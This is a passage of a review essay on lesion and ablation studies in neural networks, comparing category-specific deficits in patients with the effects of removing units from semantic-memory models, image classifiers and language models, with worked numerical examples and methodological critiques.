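French and Mareschal also used measured features instead of invented ones. They took 13 measurements, including leg length and number of angles, from examples of butterflies and chairs. Butterflies vary less than chairs, and random damage to the networks usually caused a larger deficit for butterflies, though it occasionally caused a deficit for chairs. Networks that rehearsed old knowledge while learning new items used only 2 of their 32 hidden units to represent butterflies and 19 to represent chairs. French and Mareschal argue that losing a unit or two therefore removes a larger share of the butterfly representation.

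However, random damage is also less likely to hit those two units. If we remove 4 of the 32 units, each category loses an eighth of its units on average. The butterflies keep both units about three times in four, and otherwise lose one or both. Having few units should make the damage more variable but not necessarily worse on average, so the butterflies' similarity to each other may explain part of their disadvantage. Comparing two categories also can't show that living things in general are more vulnerable.

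### Preferences that come from connections

Lambon Ralph and colleagues damaged only their network's hub, which processes every category in the same way. Chen, Lambon Ralph and Rogers (2017), in *A unified model of human semantic knowledge and its disorders*, asked how other parts of a network could come to respond more strongly to one category. They combined 49 brain-imaging studies to find areas that respond differently to animals and artefacts, used scans of 24 people to estimate which areas are connected, and built a network with the same layout.

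Separate layers of this network represent how things look, the words for them, what they are for and how people handle them. Intermediate layers connect these layers to each other and to a hub. The network learned about 24 animals and 24 tools. The animals had more visual features than the tools and resembled each other more, and only the tools had features for function and handling.

Chen and colleagues trained 15 copies of a network from different starting weights and measured the activity in each layer. Layers close to those for function and handling responded more to tools. Within the visual layer, units with stronger links to handling also came to respond more to tools, while units further away responded more to animals. These preferences were graded, and the hub still processed both categories. When the researchers trained the network without visual information, the preference for animals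 disappeared but that for tools remained, as studies have found in people born blind.

A unit can become more active for one category because of its connections, without being assigned to that category. But parts of this result follow from how Chen and colleagues set up the network. They switched off every handling feature for animals, so the handling layer could hardly become more active for animals. They also made some visual units learn their links to handling faster than others, to match the brain's anatomy. The intermediate layers are more informative because they had no features of their own, and their differences in activity between categories arose through training.

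The effect of damage also depended on which connections were damaged. Cutting connections around the function layer impaired tool naming more than animal naming, as in patients who had surgery for tumours in the left temporal lobe. Weakening visual input slowed animal naming, because animals look more alike than tools do. Cutting connections to the hub impaired both categories equally, as in semantic dementia.

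To model herpes encephalitis, Chen and colleagues damaged the network exactly as they had for semantic dementia, then retrained it. They reasoned that herpes encephalitis strikes suddenly and patients then have time to recover, whereas semantic dementia gets worse over years. After retraining, the network was worse at animals than at tools. The intact layers for function and handling helped it relearn the tools, while the animals were harder to separate again in a damaged hub because they are similar to one another. In this account, the category deficit arises during recovery and does not require the random weight changes that Lambon Ralph and colleagues used ten years earlier.

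Chen and colleagues also tried a version of the model in which herpes encephalitis does extra damage to the connections between the hub and the visual units that respond most strongly to animals. This produced a deficit for animals even without retraining, so the location of the damage might explain part of the difference between the diseases.

In both versions, relearning made the category effect larger after severe damage but smaller after mild damage. Chen and colleagues found the same interaction in 19 published cases of herpes encephalitis, using the time since the illness as a measure of relearning. They did not find it in patients whose deficits had other causes. However, time is a rough measure of relearning, and all 19 patients came to researchers' attention because of a category deficit.

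### Broad and fine distinctions

Patients with semantic dementia often lose fine distinctions before broad ones. They may call a cat a dog at first, and later know only that it is an animal, or confuse it with something that isn't an animal. Networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, explained this order for linear networks, whose units only add up weighted inputs. They used singular value decomposition, which breaks a table of numbers into simpler patterns and ranks them by size.

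Here is a small table of items and properties, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

| Item | Solid | Breathes | Manufactured | Barks | Meows | Drives nails | Stirs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hammer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Spoon | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The decomposition expresses the table as a sum of four parts. Each part combines a pattern over items, a pattern over properties, and a singular value, which measures how much of the table the part accounts for. In symbols, if M is the table:

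M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + s₄u₄v₄ᵀ

Here u is a column of numbers, one for each item, and vᵀ is a row of numbers, one for each property. Both are scaled to length one, and s is the singular value.

1. The largest part has the same value, ½, for all four items. To find its properties, we multiply each column of the table by these values and add up. This gives 2 for solid, 1 each for breathes and manufactured, and ½ for each of the others. The length of this list is √(4 + 1 + 1 + 4 × ¼) = √7, so the singular value is about 2.65.

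2. The next part separates animals from implements, with ½ for dog and cat and −½ for hammer and spoon. The same calculation gives 0 for solid, 1 for breathes, −1 for manufactured, ½ for barks and meows, and −½ for driving nails and stirring. The singular value is √3, or about 1.73.

3. The last two parts separate dog from cat and hammer from spoon. Each involves only two properties, and each has a singular value of 1.

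Animals and implements differ in more properties than dogs and cats do, and the distinction applies to more items. This is why its singular value is larger. If we rebuild the row for "dog" by adding one part at a time, we get:

| Parts included | Solid | Breathes | Manufactured | Barks | Meows | Drives nails | Stirs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
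| Adding animal or implement | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Adding dog or cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear network with a hidden layer, trained from small weights, learns parts with larger singular values faster. It therefore passes through something like these three stages, and classifies a dog as an animal before it can distinguish it from a cat.

It might seem that damage should simply reverse this order. Jarvis, Klar and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Role of Relearning in Semantic Dementia*, found that it does not do so by itself. They trained a linear network on items in a hierarchy and then deleted its hidden units one after another. In one version they left the remaining weights alone, and in another they retrained the network after each deletion. They also repeated the experiment with a hidden layer of ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. These are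 the errors at the broadest and finest levels of the hierarchy, as percentages relative to a naive model:

| Hidden units | Retraining after each deletion | Broadest level | Finest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 58.25% | 79.88% |
| Linear | 200 rounds | 0% | 62.50% |
| ReLU | None | 51.50% | 84.50% |
| ReLU | 200 rounds | 2.75% | 62.50% |

Without retraining, the network lost information at every level of the hierarchy at once. The finest level had larger errors, but the broadest was already badly damaged. With retraining, the network kept the broadest distinctions almost intact but lost many of the finest ones.

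The four-item example shows why retraining matters. Each hidden unit usually carries some of every distinction, so deleting one weakens them all. A linear network can store at most as many independent parts as it has hidden units. If at least four units remain, retraining can restore the whole table. With only two, the most accurate solution is to keep the two parts with the largest singular values. The network still separates animals from implements, but it gives both dog and cat a value of 0.5 for barking and 0.5 for meowing.

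Frequency also affects which errors the network makes. Jarvis and colleagues presented some items twice as often during retraining, and the network began to give rarer items the features of the common ones. If our example network were trained on dogs more often than cats, its merged concept of the two would include barking more strongly than meowing, and it would mistake cats for dogs. Patients with semantic dementia make similar errors, calling unusual members of a category by the name of its most typical member.

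The ReLU results indicate that a nonlinear hidden layer does not remove the need for retraining. But Jarvis and colleagues kept the output linear in every version, and they note that earlier models relied on a threshold at the output to reproduce semantic dementia. A network that must choose one name also has a nonlinear output. In the table, dog differs from cat in two properties and from hammer in four, so its pattern is √2 (about 1.41) from the cat's and 2 from the hammer's. If damage moves the dog's pattern 0.8 towards the cat's, a network that names the nearest item will call the dog a cat, because 0.8 is more than half of 1.41. The same shift towards the hammer's pattern will not make it call the dog a hammer. Equal damage can therefore cause fine errors before broad ones without any retraining. Most classifiers choose a single label, so if ablation reduces their accuracy on fine distinctions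 first, that does not show that those distinctions were damaged first inside the network.

Jarvis and colleagues propose that people with semantic dementia keep relearning as the disease progresses. Chen and colleagues simulated the same disease without relearning, and used relearning to explain why herpes encephalitis impairs knowledge of animals more. If both groups of patients relearn, Chen and colleagues need another explanation for the difference between them, such as the location of the damage or the contrast between many small losses and one large one. Jarvis and colleagues' simulations do not settle this, because they compared levels of a hierarchy rather than a crowded category with a sparse one.

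## Removing units from image networks

The networks used to simulate patients learned a few dozen items, whose features researchers had usually written by hand. A network that classifies photographs develops its own features from thousands or millions of images. Because nobody specifies which features animals should share, removing the network's units gives better evidence of how training arranges concepts. Researchers first removed one unit at a time, and their results seemed to conflict.

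### Does a selective unit matter?

A common way to study an image network is to find the pictures that activate a unit most. Some units respond most to dog heads or bicycle wheels. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues tested whether networks need such units to recognise the corresponding objects. They gave every unit a class selectivity index, which is 1 for a unit active for only one class, and then set units to zero one at a time. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, they treated all the outputs of one filter as a single unit.

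They then compared each unit's selectivity with how much removing it raised the network's error on new images. A correlation of 1 would mean the most selective units always mattered most, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Network | Training images | Correlation between selectivity and damage |
|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | MNIST, handwritten digits | 0.095 |
| 11 convolutional layers | CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | −0.428 |
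| 50-layer residual network | ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | Selective units mattered no more than others |

In the CIFAR-10 network, removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this relationship came from the early layers, and in later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated. The results were similar with mutual information, a measure that also captures information a unit carries about several classes.

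Morcos and colleagues also compared networks trained with and without batch normalisation, a method that rescales each unit's values during training. Units in the networks trained with it were much less selective, yet these networks withstood the removal of many units better. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might harm a network, and that focusing on such units to understand networks could mislead researchers. But they measured selectivity only for whole classes, so units selective for a shape or a texture might still matter.

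### Losses hidden in the average

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured how removing individual units changed a network's accuracy on each class. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One unit in the AlexNet trained on Places was most active for beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

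The overall drop in accuracy is the average of the drops on all 365 classes, so the 23-point drop on youth hostels contributes 23/365 = 0.06 points and the 15-point drop on bedrooms contributes 15/365 = 0.04. Together they make up about half of the overall 0.2-point drop. Removing another unit, which was most active for waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. More than half of the units in the network's last convolutional layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points when removed individually, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

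Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selective units were not especially important for overall accuracy. But the more selective a unit was, the larger the loss on its worst-affected class tended to be. An invented example with 100 classes shows how both results can hold:

| Unit removed | Loss on the worst class | Loss on each other class | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 20 points | 0 | 0.2 points |
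| Unselective | 1 point | 1 point | 1 point |

The selective unit does a fifth as much damage on average, but only its removal causes a selective failure.

Averaging is a weaker explanation for the digits and CIFAR-10, which have only ten classes each. A 20-point loss on one class would lower the average by 2 points, which should be easy to notice. Duplicate units may be part of the explanation for these two datasets.

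The largest loss among 365 classes will look large partly by chance, especially with only 200 test images per class. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by mixing all the units of a layer into an equal number of random directions, which together held the same information, and removing those directions one at a time. This hurt the worst-affected classes less than removing actual units did, so the class-specific damage depended on which directions they removed, and chance alone would not explain it.

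Another test used the properties of units in three trained networks to predict which class would be most harmed by removing each unit in two others. Predictions from the best single measure, how closely a unit's activity matched labelled objects and textures in the images, were right 38.67 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.3 per cent for picking one of the 365 classes at random. A unit's preferred images therefore help predict which class depends on it most, but the predictions were wrong for most units, so finding out reliably still requires removing the unit.

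Training methods also affect how much removing one unit can reduce accuracy on a class. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with dropout, which switched off a random half of the units in its last convolutional layer at each training step. Removing any one of those units after training did far less damage to its worst-affected class than it did without dropout, but the worst losses grew in the layer before. Class information had become more widely spread in the last convolutional layer and more concentrated in the previous one, so an experimenter who tested only the last convolutional layer might wrongly conclude that the network had no class-specific units.

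### Training a network to do without selective units

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* that neither kind of ablation could show whether a network needs selective units. A network adjusts to all its units during training, so removing one later shows only that the rest had come to depend on it. The network might have learned the task equally well without selective units.

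To find out, they changed what the network was trying to minimise during training:

training loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity. For example, if α is −2, a network with an average selectivity of 0.4 has a penalty of 0.8, and one with an average of 0.1 has a penalty of 0.2. Training then favours the less selective network unless it makes more classification errors. A positive α rewards selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos left the final layer out of the average because each of its units must stand for one class. They trained 20 copies of the network for each value of α.

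| Network and images | Change in average selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | Reduced | Up to just over 2% higher |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 2.5 | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 20 | About 2% lower |
| All the networks tested | Increased | Lower |

Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the penalty had merely spread each selective feature over several units, where measuring single units would not detect it. They searched for the combinations of units with the highest selectivity and found that these had also become less selective, so the penalty had not just spread the features out.

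The penalty also limits the number of units that respond to a whole category. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes, so a unit equally active for every animal and inactive for every vehicle would have a selectivity index of 0.29. A network whose average selectivity is close to zero can't have many units like this, so it must distinguish the classes through patterns across many weakly selective units.

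The three studies are compatible. Zhou and colleagues found that networks with ordinary training often have units that matter a great deal to a few classes and little to the rest. Those units need not matter most to overall performance, which Morcos and colleagues measured, and Leavitt and Morcos showed that a network can learn the task with hardly any of them. A selective failure after ablation is therefore evidence about the solution that one network reached. Another network could classify the same images equally well without any single unit whose removal impairs one class.

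### From single units to groups

If a class depends on several partly redundant units, removing them together should do more damage than removing any one. Zhou and colleagues tested this by repeatedly removing whichever unit lowered accuracy on a chosen class the most. On average, removing five units from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 percentage points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of units at random had a negligible effect.

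This supports the idea that units duplicate each other or work together, but it is weaker evidence for selectivity. The researchers chose units whose removal damaged one class, then plotted the damage to that class. The same units might also have been important for many other classes. To show a selective failure, the researchers would need to measure the damage to all the other classes after each step.

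Faces are a natural test for larger groups of units, because the human brain has areas that respond much more to faces than to objects. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues asked whether training alone could produce such a division. According to the summary in *A tale of two lexica*, a study of how networks represent words, they first trained two networks with the same architecture, one on faces and one on objects. Each network did worse on the other's task than the network trained for it, so features good for recognising objects are evidently not the best for recognising faces.

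They also trained networks on both tasks at once, without reserving any units for faces. MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition* reports that the early stages of such a network handled both tasks, but the final stages developed parts dedicated to faces.

How far a network divided into separate parts varied with the pair of tasks it learned. According to an abstract for a talk on this work, listed by World Wide, networks divided less when they learned to recognise food or cars alongside objects. Learning two visual tasks is therefore not enough to divide a network cleanly, and the degree of division seems to depend on how different the features for the two tasks need to be.

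If a network separates face and object recognition in its later layers, removing the later units that matter most for one task should impair that task but largely spare the other, a pattern called a double dissociation. In the early layers, which both tasks share, removing the units that matter most for either task should impair both. Caramazza and Shelton's domain-specific hypothesis attributes special circuits for faces and animals to natural selection, but a network can develop specialised parts for faces through training alone. Finding a specialised part therefore does not prove that it was inborn, though the network result does not show how the brain acquired its face areas.

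### Suppressing face-selective units

The face units in an ordinary network can lie anywhere in a layer, because their positions don't affect how the network works. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) made position matter in Topo-Omni, a modified version of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which takes images, sound and text. They gave every unit a fixed place on a flat sheet and trained the model to make nearby units respond similarly.

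For each pair of units in a small patch of the sheet, they calculated how strongly the units' responses correlated and how close together the units were. They defined closeness as 1/(1 + distance), so two units one step apart score 0.5 and two units nine steps apart score 0.1. The training penalty was:

spatial loss = ½ × (1 − correlation between similarity of response and closeness)

The penalty approaches zero as the correlation approaches 1, which happens when the closest pairs respond most alike, and it approaches 1 when they respond least alike. The model also learned to reproduce the captions that the original Qwen model had generated for 4,364 videos, which kept its abilities from declining as the sheet became more orderly. On OmniBench, a test that combines images, sound and text, it scored 43.8 per cent, compared with 43.4 per cent for the original.

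Clusters of units selective for faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written words formed in the part of the sheet that processes images. AlKhamissi and colleagues also trained a comparison model without the spatial penalty. Its selective units were similar in number and strength but scattered across the sheet. The penalty therefore grouped the selective units but was not needed for them to develop.

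They then suppressed the 10 per cent of units in the image-processing part that were most selective for faces. In separate tests, they suppressed units selective for bodies, scenes or objects:

| Units suppressed | Accuracy on faces | Accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects |
|---|---|---|
| Face-selective | Near zero | Largely intact |
| Body-, scene- or object-selective | Slightly reduced | Not reported |

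The other suppressions are a good control for general damage, because they also disturbed selective units in the same part of the model but left face recognition almost intact. However, the results do not show a double dissociation, which would require, for example, that suppressing scene units impairs scene recognition while sparing face recognition. If suppressing scene units did not impair scene recognition either, the intervention might have been too weak to have any effect.

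The effect may be weaker for bodies, scenes and objects than for faces. AlKhamissi and colleagues also did the reverse of suppression, pushing units towards their typical response to a category. When they did this to 15 per cent of the face-selective units, the model detected a face in nearly every image. Doing the same to body, scene and object units had similar but much weaker effects.

The face units were also the most selective of the visual clusters, but they were far from responding only to faces. AlKhamissi and colleagues measured selectivity with d′, the difference between two average responses divided by how much the responses vary. The d′ was 0.36 for faces, 0.21 for scenes and for bodies, 0.19 for words and 0.14 for objects. If responses follow a normal distribution, a d′ of 0.36 means that a randomly chosen face produces a stronger response than a randomly chosen non-face only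 about 60 per cent of the time. Many such units together can still carry a clear signal, because their separate errors partly cancel out.

The body cluster responded about as strongly to faces as to bodies, yet suppressing body units barely affected face recognition. Activity alone would have been a poor guide to which units face recognition depended on. The form of the intervention may also have contributed to the weak effect, because it targets the difference between bodies and all other categories, including faces. This difference may have been small.

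### What suppression leaves behind

AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the face units are necessary for recognising faces. This is less certain than it appears from the accuracy figures, because of how they suppressed the units. They subtracted the chosen units' average response to other categories from their average response to faces, then subtracted the resulting "face vector" from the units' values for every input, instead of setting the units to zero or to their mean.

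Suppose a unit has an average value of 5 for faces and 3 for scenes. Its entry in the face vector is 5 − 3 = 2, if scenes are the only other category. These are the results of subtracting the vector once and of mean ablation:

| Picture | Intact | Face vector subtracted | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Scene | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Difference | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Mean ablation gives these units the same values for a face and a scene, so later layers can't use them to tell the two apart. Subtracting the face vector gives a face the values that a scene used to have, but the values for the two pictures still differ. The units therefore still carry the information, although later layers may process it wrongly because they were trained on different values. The loss of face recognition after subtraction shows that these units strongly influence whether the model identifies a face, but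 not that the model would fail if they carried no information about faces.

The size of the loss also fits a shift towards other answers. A model that could no longer recognise faces and guessed evenly among faces, bodies, scenes and objects would still be right about a quarter of the time, but this model's accuracy was near zero. It might have mistaken faces for bodies or objects, or become biased against answering "face" for any image. Testing whether the model could tell if two pictures showed the same person, without requiring the word "face", would help to distinguish these explanations. Repeating the experiment with mean ablation would test whether the units are necessary.

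AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The sheet has no hemispheres or folds, and its clusters do not match the detailed layout of a human brain. The public data they used to check the known areas came from only six people. They trained the model on few videos for its size, and because it learned to imitate the original Qwen, nobody knows whether the same clusters would form in a model trained from scratch.

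### A category or a visual property

Even a perfectly selective failure does not establish what the removed units represented. Zhou and colleagues studied a unit that responded to trade signs on a white background. Removing it impaired the recognition of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. An experimenter who had tested only vehicles and animals might have called this a vehicle unit, but the effect on pop bottles suggests that the network used lettering on a pale surface to recognise all three.

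Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026), in *Beyond Routing*, found a similar problem in networks divided into "experts", which are smaller networks that each process only some of the images. They trained these on photographs without labels and then looked for the images that activated each expert most. In a test set with ten classes, one expert seemed to respond most to deer. They repeated the search with THINGS, a collection of 26,107 images covering 1,854 kinds of object, and found that the expert responded most to grainy images with much fine detail, a texture that the deer photographs happened to have.

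They did not remove any experts, but the example shows which pictures an ablation experiment would need. If a set of units seems selective for deer or for animals in general, the two explanations predict different losses:

| Picture | If the units represent animals | If the units represent fine texture |
|---|---|---|
| Deer in long grass | Large loss | Large loss |
| Dolphin in clear water | Large loss | Small loss |
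| Gravel | Small loss | Large loss |
| Plain white plate | Small loss | Small loss |

A test that used only the deer and the plate could not separate the effects of category and visual properties, and both can matter. Across all their networks, Tangtartharakul and Storrs found that the clearest division among experts was between animate and inanimate things, though many also preferred particular colours, shapes or textures.

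Brain researchers face the same difficulty with areas they call category-selective. Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex*, examined how the face area in three people responded to 720 kinds of thing. The responses formed a single continuous distribution, with no gap between faces and everything else, although comparing only nine kinds of face with nine kinds of object would suggest two distinct groups. Ritchie and colleagues argue that these areas represent whatever visual properties are useful for a behaviour, such as dealing with other people, and that category-selectivity is a side effect.

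Their argument is compatible with real specialisation. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* describes networks fitted to recorded brain activity, one for each of several visual areas. Features from the network fitted to the face area were more useful for telling faces apart than features from the other networks. Visual properties can therefore be especially useful for one category even if they are also present in others.

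### A patient and a damaged network

Seijdel, Scholte and de Haan, in *Visual features drive the category-specific impairments on categorization tasks*, tried to decide between the two explanations by testing a patient, M.S. Herpes encephalitis in 1970 had destroyed most of the underside of both his temporal lobes, and in earlier tests he had much more trouble with living than nonliving things. Seijdel and colleagues showed him photographs and asked him to classify scenes as natural or man-made, and objects as animate or inanimate. The animate objects were dogs, cats, butterflies and flies, and the inanimate ones were cars, buses, cabinets and chairs.

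The researchers took ResNet-10, a small convolutional network already trained on photographs, and trained it further on each of the same tasks. The intact network correctly classified more than 95 per cent of the images in every group. They then removed its last block of layers but kept the connection that bypasses the block, so information could still reach the output.

| Task | Patient M.S. | Network without its last block |
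|---|---|---|
| Scenes | Better with natural scenes | Worse with man-made scenes, slightly better with natural ones |
| Objects | Better with inanimate objects | Worse with animate objects |

M.S. did worse with animals, as expected, but better with natural scenes, which does not fit a general loss of knowledge about natural things. The damaged network had the same pattern, although everything it had learned about living things came from pictures. Seijdel and colleagues conclude that visual differences between the groups of images can explain the impairment. Even an intact network with only six layers made slightly more errors with man-made scenes and animals, which suggests that these images were harder to classify.

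The argument has two weak points. Many of the natural scenes showed beaches and mountains, which are not alive, so a patient who had lost knowledge of animals and plants might still recognise them. Both tasks also allowed only two answers, so the damage may have made the network give one of them more often without greatly reducing its ability to tell the images apart. Removing earlier blocks did make the network give almost every picture the same answer, although which answer it gave varied between copies of the network. Removing the last block produced a milder pattern, but the slight improvement on natural scenes suggests that a bias towards one answer may have contributed there too.

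Seijdel and colleagues also did not identify which visual properties caused the errors. They mention that M.S. had particular difficulty recognising insects as animate, and that insects are more "spiky" than mammals, a property that may help to organise the corresponding part of the brain. M.S. also had more difficulty with living than non-living things when he had to imagine them or recall facts about them without a photograph. Poor image analysis can't by itself explain those failures, although damaged visual knowledge might contribute to them.

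The same uncertainty applies to Topo-Omni. Its face units responded more to faces than to bodies, scenes, objects or words, but they may have been responding to the typical outline of a face and the arrangement of its parts. AlKhamissi and colleagues could learn more by suppressing those units and testing the model on things that look like faces, such as some electrical sockets, and on real faces whose usual arrangement is hard to see. They also used the model to search for new categories in brain scans of people watching videos, and reported areas that respond to animals and to natural landscapes. However, all 135 animal clips came from one video and all 105 landscape clips from another, so those areas may have been responding to something else that set the two videos apart from the rest.

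## Removing neurons from language models

Removing some neurons from a language model can impair one kind of answer and spare another. If the model was trained only on text, textures and outlines cannot explain this, because it has never processed a photograph, but the wording of the questions can. For example, a neuron that seems to represent companies may respond mainly to the word "headquarters". Most researchers who remove neurons from these models have looked for neurons that handle something other than categories of things, such as one kind of fact, reasoning or grammar. A model could lose any of these neurons and still answer questions about animals as accurately as questions about tools.

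### Facts with the same relation

The fact that Cadillac has its headquarters in Detroit links a subject (Cadillac) to an object (Detroit) through a relation (company headquarters). In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that represent a relation regardless of the subject. They tested two Llama-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 12 relations, including a company's headquarters, a person's mother and a star's constellation.

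For each relation, they took questions that the model answered correctly and four times as many about other relations. They averaged each feed-forward neuron's value over the words of each question, then ranked the neurons by average precision, which measures how well a neuron's value picks out the questions about that relation. Suppose we sort ten questions by a neuron's value, highest first, and two are about headquarters. If those two come first and third, the precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, which averages 0.83. If they come fifth and tenth, the precision is 1/5 and 2/10, which averages 0.2.

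Liu and colleagues set the 3,000 highest-ranked neurons to zero, less than 0.5 per cent of the feed-forward neurons in either model. Accuracy fell clearly on the questions they had used to find the neurons, while removing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. For most relations, accuracy also fell on 50 new facts about different subjects, so the neurons did not just store particular facts.

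The new questions had the same wording as the old ones, so the neurons might still have responded to the wording. But removing neurons found with English questions usually lowered accuracy in German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese too. In the larger model, though, removing the neurons for a landmark's country eliminated the correct answers in English but not in German.

The effects on other relations were uneven:

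| Neurons removed | Relation tested | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An athlete's sport | An athlete's position | Large drop |
| An athlete's position | An athlete's sport | No comparable drop |
| A person's father | A person's mother | Drop |
| A star's constellation | A landmark's continent | Drop |
| A landmark's country | A landmark's continent | Rise in the smaller model, drop in the larger |
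| A company's chief executive | A company's headquarters | Slight rise |

Liu and colleagues suggest that the model must determine the sport before it can determine the position. If so, the one-way effect comes from the order of the steps and does not show that the model stores the two kinds of fact separately. The number of neurons that two relations share also poorly predicts how much removing one relation's neurons will harm the other.

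Removing more neurons made the damage less selective. In the smaller model, removing only 50 lowered accuracy on constellations from 80 to 50 per cent. Average accuracy on the other relations stayed roughly stable until 3,000 to 10,000 neurons had been removed, then fell. Removing 50,000 neurons, about 6 per cent of the feed-forward total, seldom brought accuracy on other relations close to zero, but removing the 50,000 ranked highest for headquarters did so for every relation. Some loss of selectivity is unavoidable, because once accuracy on the chosen relation reaches zero, further damage can only lower accuracy on other relations.

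Within a relation, some facts failed while others survived. Liu and colleagues found 103 answers that were right after they removed 1,000 neurons and wrong after they removed 3,000. When they removed only the 2,000 additional neurons, 78 of the 103 stayed right. Most of these failures therefore depended on losing both sets of neurons, as we would expect if several partly redundant neurons support each fact. Facts that survived the removal of 3,000 neurons tended to appear more often in a large collection of web text, though the difference was statistically significant only in the larger model.

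### Broad abilities

Brain scans show partly separate networks for language, formal reasoning such as arithmetic and logic, reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about other people. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters divide in the same way. It used 46 tasks, of which 8 tested language, 20 formal reasoning, 9 physical reasoning and 9 social reasoning. Each item was a pair of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.

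With an attribution method, they selected the 0.1 per cent of neurons that mattered most for each task. The sets for two tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.9 per cent on average, compared with 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. They then removed each task's neurons and tested the models on every other task:

| Domain of the removed neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in that domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
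|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Performance in each domain also fell much more when that domain's own neurons were removed than when other neurons were, so the selectivity does not come from one domain being more fragile. Models without their language neurons made grammatical errors but mostly still reasoned correctly, while models without their physical reasoning neurons wrote grammatical sentences but reached wrong conclusions.

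The separation is clearest for language and weakest for physical and social reasoning, where losses within the domain were only about four times those outside it. Han and colleagues report an overall loss of 25.9 per cent within domains, but formal reasoning weighs most heavily in this average because its 20 tasks account for 380 (20 × 19) of the 580 ordered task pairs within the four domains. If each domain counted equally, the average would be (20.4 + 32.0 + 16.0 + 7.9)/4 = 19.1 per cent.

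Some tasks within a domain are also very similar. Several arithmetic tasks differ mainly in whether they use digits or words, and five of the eight language tasks test grammatical agreement. Neurons for agreement could therefore account for much of the loss on "language". To find out how general the language neurons are, we would need the losses on pairs of dissimilar tasks, such as agreement and naming a word's broader category.

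In their main experiment, Han and colleagues gave the neurons the values they would have had for the other problem in the pair. For 86 + 15, the neurons would carry signals from 86 + 16, which could push the model towards 102. However, setting the neurons to zero or to their mean gave similar results, so misleading signals are probably not the main explanation.

The domains also differ in subject matter, which is a harder problem. Physical questions mention objects and materials, while social questions mention people and feelings, so a division between people and objects could look like a division between two kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis with GPT-2, an older model that represents the meanings of such words but could not do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. Similarity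 between the questions did not fully explain the overlap in the newer models either.

These controls make it unlikely that vocabulary alone produced the domains, but they don't rule out that subject matter contributed. A more direct test would compare physical questions about people, such as whether a person would float in very salty water, with physical questions about objects. If removing physical reasoning neurons impaired performance on both equally, the neurons would be specific to the reasoning and not to the things involved.

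### Grammar and meaning

A language model might lose its ability to handle one part of speech while keeping others. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment that removed 5,228 neurons, 1.1 per cent of the total, selected for their links to parts of speech such as nouns and verbs. The model's predicted next word changed to a different part of speech in 41.2 per cent of cases, compared with 3.6 per cent when the researchers removed the same number of random neurons. A change is not always an error, because many sentences can continue with either a noun or an adjective. The average also does not show whether removing the neurons linked to nouns affected nouns more than verbs.

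Other components serve both grammar and meaning. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) tested OLMoE, a language model divided into many small networks called experts. Removing one expert lowered the model's score on judging whether sentences have similar meanings from 0.57 to 0.45, and its score on a grammar test from 75.4 to 71.8. An experimenter who had run only one of these tests could have concluded that the expert served only grammar or only meaning.

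### Simulated aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage. Speech in Broca's aphasia is halting and fragmentary, while speech in Wernicke's aphasia is fluent but often makes little sense. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* tests whether damage to different parts of a language model produces similarly distinct sets of symptoms.

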